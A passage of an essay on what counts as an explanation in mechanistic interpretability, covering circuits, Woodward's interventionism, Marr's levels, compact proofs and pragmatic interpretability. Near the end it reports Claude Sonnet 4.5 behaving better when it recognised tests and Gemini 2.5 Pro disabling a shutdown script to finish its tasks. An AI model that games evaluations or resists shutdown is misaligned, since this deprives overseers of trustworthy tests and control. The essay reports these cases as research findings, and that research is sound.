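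Testing a map on new inputs works only if researchers know in advance which differences between inputs matter. Tests on new sentences with old names did not expose the random model. The formulas with P, Q and R were also tested on new inputs, and the non-linear maps still did not distinguish between them. Success on new inputs can therefore show that a map has done more than memorise its training data, but still not show which algorithm the network uses. On a small domain, testing on new inputs may be impossible. XOR, for example, has only four inputs, and a researcher will normally have used them all.

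The last option is to accept that several explanations can be valid. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. Anyone who only wants to predict or control a network's outputs can also accept several explanations. But then whether "this network implements this rule" is true depends on the chosen map and level of detail as well as on the network. Two accounts of the XOR network can give the same predictions for every swap that researchers have tried and still place the same step in different neurons, so they may predict different results when someone changes one of those neurons in a new way.

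## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour

Several accounts of the same network can pass every test researchers have tried, and they have found no rule for many behaviours. Whether circuit analysis explains anything in these cases depends on what an explanation must provide, which philosophers of science debated long before circuit analysis existed.

### The argument for requiring a rule

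One argument holds that a circuit without a rule doesn't explain behaviour:

1. To explain a model's behaviour is to state what the model would do across a range of inputs.
2. A circuit found on one prompt doesn't provide this.
3. Such a circuit therefore explains one event and not a behaviour.

The argument has a precedent in Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account (1948), which defines an explanation as a sound deduction with at least one general law among its premises. For example, a gas expanded because it was heated at constant pressure and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. A law must also be more than a true generalisation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which might be true only by coincidence. A behavioural rule could also hold for a model by coincidence,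 if the model gave the predicted output on each prompt for an unrelated reason.

Stating what a model would do isn't enough to explain its behaviour. For example, a table of a model's answers to every possible sum doesn't explain any of those answers. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation must still include a general statement of what the model would do.

An attribution graph on its own describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt. The graph for "the state containing Dallas", for example, has no nodes for Denver or Colorado. But researchers usually run further tests. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the circuit. The evidence for the greater-than and addition circuits also comes from many prompts. Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit on thousands of sentences,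 and Ameisen and colleagues traced the addition circuit on 36 + 59 but mapped the features on every sum in the domain.

The conclusion draws a real distinction, but an explanation of a single event can be what someone needs. For example, a person may want to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one particular answer, credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

If an explanation must include a rule, the greater-than circuit comes close to qualifying. GPT-2 small follows a short rule on a stated domain, and the circuit shows roughly how, though nobody has derived the exact cutoff for every start year from the features. The addition circuit is further from qualifying. The rule is $a + b$, but the known features and their strengths don't specify a procedure that gives the model's answer to each sum.

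### Mechanisms without laws

Since about 2000, philosophers known as the new mechanists have argued that showing how parts produce an effect is enough to explain it, even without a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces their view partly to the scarcity of laws in the life sciences.

*Explanation*, by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, says that "biologists explain why by explaining how". Its example is the last phase of the process by which cells obtain energy. It gives a ratio of at most three molecules of ATP, which stores energy, for each oxygen molecule. This ratio only describes what happens, even if one calls it a law. The explanation is that the main reaction that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence leading from food to water.

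The rule "GPT-2 small continues a span of years with a later year" is something to be explained rather than an explanation of the model's behaviour. The explanation is that some attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLPs raise the scores of later years.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They also expect researchers to identify the conditions in which it works. Yeast cells, for example, ferment only when glucose and a molecule called ADP are available and oxygen is not. Similarly, the greater-than circuit works only when the year splits into two-digit tokens. On this account, biologists start from a particular case rather than a universal statement. They model that case and then investigate how others resemble it or differ, much as Franco and colleagues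 compared circuits for the two orders of names.

Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, defend explanations of single events, such as how AIDS first reached South Korea. A mechanism can also be unreliable, like a rusty chainsaw that seldom starts, or the release of neurotransmitters, which works about one time in ten. An explanation has to show how the mechanism works when it does work. By this standard, a faithful attribution graph for one prompt counts as an explanation, even if the model never uses the same circuit again.

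The philosopher Bert Leuridan argued that models of mechanisms have to include "pragmatic laws", meaning regularities stable enough to support prediction and control. In their reply, the mechanists Craver and Kaiser agree that scientists need such regularities to describe what they are explaining, design experiments and extend results to new cases. But they object that stating a regularity doesn't explain why it is stable.

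A mechanistic explanation can be less general than the argument for rules requires, but its faithfulness matters more. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that an incorrect mechanistic explanation describes a mechanism that isn't the one at work. A cross-layer transcoder that replaces two steps with a lookup table gives an incorrect explanation in this sense, even if all its outputs are right. Anatomists can identify the valves of a heart without a theory of circulation, but a transcoder's features come from a training procedure that might have divided the computation differently.

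The greater-than circuit meets this standard at the level of heads and MLPs, which are real parts of GPT-2 small. It accounts for most of the model's performance, but the explanation of what happens inside the MLPs is only approximate. For addition, interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself confirmed that the model computes the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. This supports the circuit as a partial sketch of the mechanism.

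### Answering what-if questions

Philosophers have also proposed a standard between a universal law and a description of one event. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. The relation between cause and outcome has to support interventions and be invariant, meaning that it still holds when other things change.

Requiring a relation to hold under interventions separates explanation from prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. This invariance is a weaker requirement than lawfulness because it comes in degrees. A relation can have exceptions, or hold only within a limited range, and still explain what happens inside that range.

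An ideal intervention changes the outcome only through the variable the researcher meant to change. Activation patching is meant to do this, but setting a feature to a negative value, or to many times its normal strength, can also disturb other parts of the model.

The rule and the circuit for greater-than both explain something about GPT-2 small, and neither makes the other unnecessary, because they can be used to answer different what-if questions. The rule predicts that if the model were given 1745 in place of 1732, it would prefer endings above 45. The rule doesn't predict what would happen if the comparison circuit received the year 1701 while the rest of the model still received 1732. The circuit predicts that the model would start to favour endings that are too early, and Hanna and colleagues found that it did.

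The greater-than circuit meets Woodward's standard for sentences that fit its template. The addition circuit meets it for some interventions. It correctly predicted the effect of swapping one lookup feature for another, but not which wrong answers the model would give when researchers suppressed a digit.

This standard keeps the reasonable part of the argument for rules, which is that an explanation has to cover some cases that didn't happen, but it doesn't require an explanation to cover a whole domain. A circuit from one prompt can meet the standard if its predictions about interventions on that prompt are right. It explains more as researchers find that the same relations hold on more prompts.

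### Whether a short rule has to exist

A requirement that every explanation contain a short rule might be impossible to meet. The rule "find the state that contains the city, then name its capital" is short, but applying it takes a list of which state each city is in and a list of state capitals, because no formula can derive Austin from Texas. Much of what a language model does may depend on a very large number of facts and exceptions like these.

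A reader made a similar objection to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an online essay in favour of fully understanding neural networks. The reader argued that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, more than any person can hold in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to such doubts by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to expect better experiments, since researchers can record and change every activation, but it doesn't imply that the explanations will be short. A weather simulation is also closed and deterministic, and its output may have no short summary.

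*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value, and measures how much the explanation shortens the proof. The better someone understands the model, the less computation the proof should need.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. With the input 51, 50, 50, 50, the 51 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 50, or about 53% of the total. This is a narrow lead over the three 50s combined, and a small error elsewhere could reverse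 it.

There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. A brute-force proof runs the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but, like the table of sums, requires no understanding of how the model works.

A shorter proof uses the way attention combines its inputs. If the model is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequence itself. Checking these versions takes far fewer steps, and because three numbers can vary, the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The researchers therefore call this the cubic proof.

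The shortest proofs also rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is. They check fewer combinations and assume the worst case for the parts they skip.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, best average bound | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

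The models in every row are the same and are right 99.9% of the time. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs leave more of the model unexamined. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points on some input, and two unexamined parts of the model could each reduce the lead by up to 2. Their effects might cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't compute these effects has to use the worst case, a reduction of 4 points, and count the input as an error.

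Better reasoning can recover some of the loss. One version of the sub-cubic proof assumed the worst about two contributions separately, even though both depend on the same number and their worst cases require different values of it. That version guaranteed only 34.9%, while a proof of about the same length that accounted for most of the shared dependence guaranteed 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same kind gave tighter bounds for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. This suggests that a more faithful explanation leads to a better proof, although even the clearest of these relationships was only moderately strong, accounting for 41% of the variation between models.

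These models have a short behavioural rule and a circuit about as simple as circuits get, yet the shortest useful proofs guarantee an accuracy about 30 percentage points below the models' actual accuracy. The main obstacle to tighter proofs is small errors with no visible pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices at once, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They speculate that there is often no short, readable description of why such errors don't build up across layers.

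If they are right, a model can follow a short rule even when there is no short explanation of why it follows the rule so reliably. That is a different problem from behaviour that is itself full of exceptions. Worst-case proof is also a very strict standard, and the researchers suggest that arguments about typical cases might avoid the problem. In principle, the same method could measure a model's agreement with any precisely stated rule, but it can't be applied to behaviour that has no precise specification.

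The studies of greater-than and addition contain no proofs of this kind, so neither circuit passes. Checking every input would be easy in both domains, since there are only about 81,000 greater-than sentences and 10,000 sums. A compact proof would have to use the circuit to avoid checking most of these inputs, and still bound the effect of everything outside the circuit. That would be hard even for the greater-than circuit, which loses some of the model's score on average and could lose more on some sentences.

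### Marr's levels of analysis

Some of the disagreement about rules comes from asking different questions about the same system. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can study a system that processes information:

| Level | Question | A cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | It adds prices to get the total |
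| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | It adds decimal digits and carries |
| Implementational | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits |

Marr thought a full understanding of a system needs all three levels of analysis. A behavioural rule belongs to the computational level, causal abstraction tests claims about the algorithmic level, and individual weights and neurons belong to the implementation level. The clock and pizza networks, for instance, are the same at the computational level, since both compute the same remainder, but they use different algorithms.

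People who argue for rules mistake the computational level for the whole explanation. Circuit analysts can make the opposite mistake by listing parts without identifying an algorithm.

The account of the greater-than circuit is strongest at the computational level and in identifying the heads and layers involved, but it describes the algorithm incompletely. For addition, the two paths give only the outline of an algorithm, so neither account is complete at all three levels.

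### Symbols and networks

Marr's scheme leaves open whether a symbolic description of a neural network is exactly or only approximately true. Two papers from 1988 took opposite sides on a closely related question about the mind.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their argument on systematicity, the fact that people who have certain abilities also have closely related ones. A person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system of symbols explains this easily because it represents the sentence as a relation with three places and can put the same names in a different order. A network might instead represent each sentence as a whole, so it could represent one without being able to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best show how the brain implements a system of symbols.

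Paul Smolensky agreed that network models needed to account for systematicity, but held that networks could do more than implement symbols. In his view, symbolic rules describe a network approximately, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and the exact description is at the level of the network's activations.

Circuit research has found cases that fit each view. Huang and colleagues recovered short programs that matched small transformers almost exactly on tasks such as copying. The weight-sparse model that closes brackets fits Smolensky's view better, since researchers used its circuit to predict where the obvious rule would fail. General language models also seem closer to Smolensky's view when they add, since they use many overlapping heuristics and $a + b$ describes their answers well but not perfectly.

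Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) renew the case for symbols in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, which relate two things, $a$ and $b$, in every possible way. A system could behave perfectly by storing all four in a list. But if every speaker of the language has exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why none is ever missing, whereas analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain it.

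This is a good reason to look beyond fidelity, and it explains why a table of sums is unsatisfying. But it doesn't show that the explanation has to be a rule inside the system. The speakers might all have the same four sentences because they learned from the same examples, and the same could be true of language models trained on similar text.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. It learns made-up words for colours and for functions such as "repeat three times", in a task similar to the one Tang and colleagues studied. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test strings from Lake and Baroni's grammar and tried every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 strings and always wrong on 25. On one string, accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was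 yellow, although the choice of colour shouldn't matter.

The model could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, the range it had seen in training, but not once or nine times. A new model trained without any rules of length four couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Someone who tested only the lengths seen in training might therefore wrongly conclude that the original model has a general rule for repetition.

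These results come from small networks trained on one narrow task. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give the new strings to people, though they strongly doubt that people would fail the same way. The results are good evidence against the claim about Lake and Baroni's model, but much weaker evidence about large language models.

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small and the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku both explain some systematicity, the tendency of related abilities to occur together, though neither is a list of symbols. In GPT-2 small, the same heads carry any two-digit start year to the same MLPs, which helps explain why a model that can complete a date range starting in 1732 can also complete one starting in 1745. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for 6 plus 9 can be used in a hundred different sums, including 36 + 59 and 46 + 59. Shared parts can explain why abilities occur together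 even when no exact rule connects them. Neither circuit meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's stricter standard, because neither guarantees that the model can handle every case.

### Comparing explanations on several qualities

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want criteria for deciding between rival explanations, and mention a case in which two groups gave apparently valid but incompatible accounts of the same model. Their framework is a collection of "explanatory virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, rather than a single standard.

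An explanation of a model's behaviour must identify causes inside the model and make predictions that could prove wrong. Among explanations that meet both requirements, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to three qualities. The explanation should be simple, fruitful (it predicts data nobody used in finding it) and hard to vary (small changes made to rescue it from a failed prediction would make it worse).

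They also value explanations that connect many observations, and define a measure of this called co-explanation:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together under explanation $E$, and the denominator is the product of their separate probabilities under $E$. Suppose a model uses one circuit for three sentences, and there is an even chance that the circuit works. If it works, all three answers are right, so the probability of three right answers is 1/2. With three unrelated circuits that each have the same chance of working, the probability would be 1/8. The shared circuit therefore has a ratio of 4 and scores log 4, while the unrelated circuits have a ratio of 1 and score 0.

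A rule without exceptions gives every correct prediction a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and the co-explanation score is 0. Co-explanation therefore measures links between uncertain predictions and does not capture the ordinary sense in which one rule covers many cases. The framework has to rely on simplicity to favour such a rule over a long table.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research is good at finding causes and making testable claims, but poor at connecting results, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. It also has few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models reuse them in many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs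 promising because these measure accuracy and simplicity together, though nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

These judgements are about methods in general, and particular circuits can do better. The greater-than circuit is fairly simple, with only 11 components, and it has some reach, since the task for prices uses nearly the same structure. The addition circuit was more fruitful, since one of its lookup features also worked well outside arithmetic problems, and it rests partly on a general principle, the parallelogram constraint. But both accounts are still too easy to vary, because the transcoder features for greater-than come from one of several possible dictionaries and researchers grouped the addition features by hand.

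### Judging explanations by their use

Another response is to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical problem instead of seeking a general standard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in 2025, as its leader described that December in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it reports that progress, including its own, was disappointing and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length or act in complex environments.

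The team now measures its work on proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for a larger safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

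The team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Without using a circuit or a rule, the researchers answered a what-if question about how the model would behave if it were less aware of being tested. The answer is approximate, because the intervention removed only part of that awareness and may have had other effects.

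The second example used no internal evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. By Woodward's standard this is a good explanation, at least for that setting, since changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

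Usefulness and understanding overlap more than the word "pragmatic" suggests. The team's suggested tasks include predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and finding a goal that other researchers secretly trained into a model. Success at either would be evidence of understanding. The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a poor test but miss real deception.

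*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing to pursue full understanding. It compares simpler methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full reverse-engineering to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working in future models without warning.

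The essay cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for choosing a name has about two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while newer circuits explain similarly complex behaviour with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven, as the author partly concedes, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be readable. The author also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures, and that full understanding might be impossible.

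For large models, the practical evidence so far favours starting with simple methods. The benefits of full understanding lie mostly in the future and are harder to test. But success on a practical task doesn't show that an explanation is true, because steering can change a behaviour without revealing what normally causes it. Starting with simple methods is also compatible with seeking fuller understanding. The DeepMind team recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can produce them easily, and would welcome complex methods that are shown to help with important tasks. In 2026, researchers were still correcting their guesses by examining model internals, as when Luger and colleagues found the unexpected cutoff in an attention head that links the parts of a year.

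The greater-than circuit does poorly when judged by its usefulness. It comes from GPT-2 small, and the DeepMind team excludes very small language models like this one from the settings it considers robustly useful, because results there may not carry over to frontier models. The addition circuit does better. It comes from a model that people used, and it gave evidence that the model's description of its own reasoning was wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on such descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use it to fix the model's arithmetic or predict its errors, so its practical value is still mostly as a warning about such descriptions.
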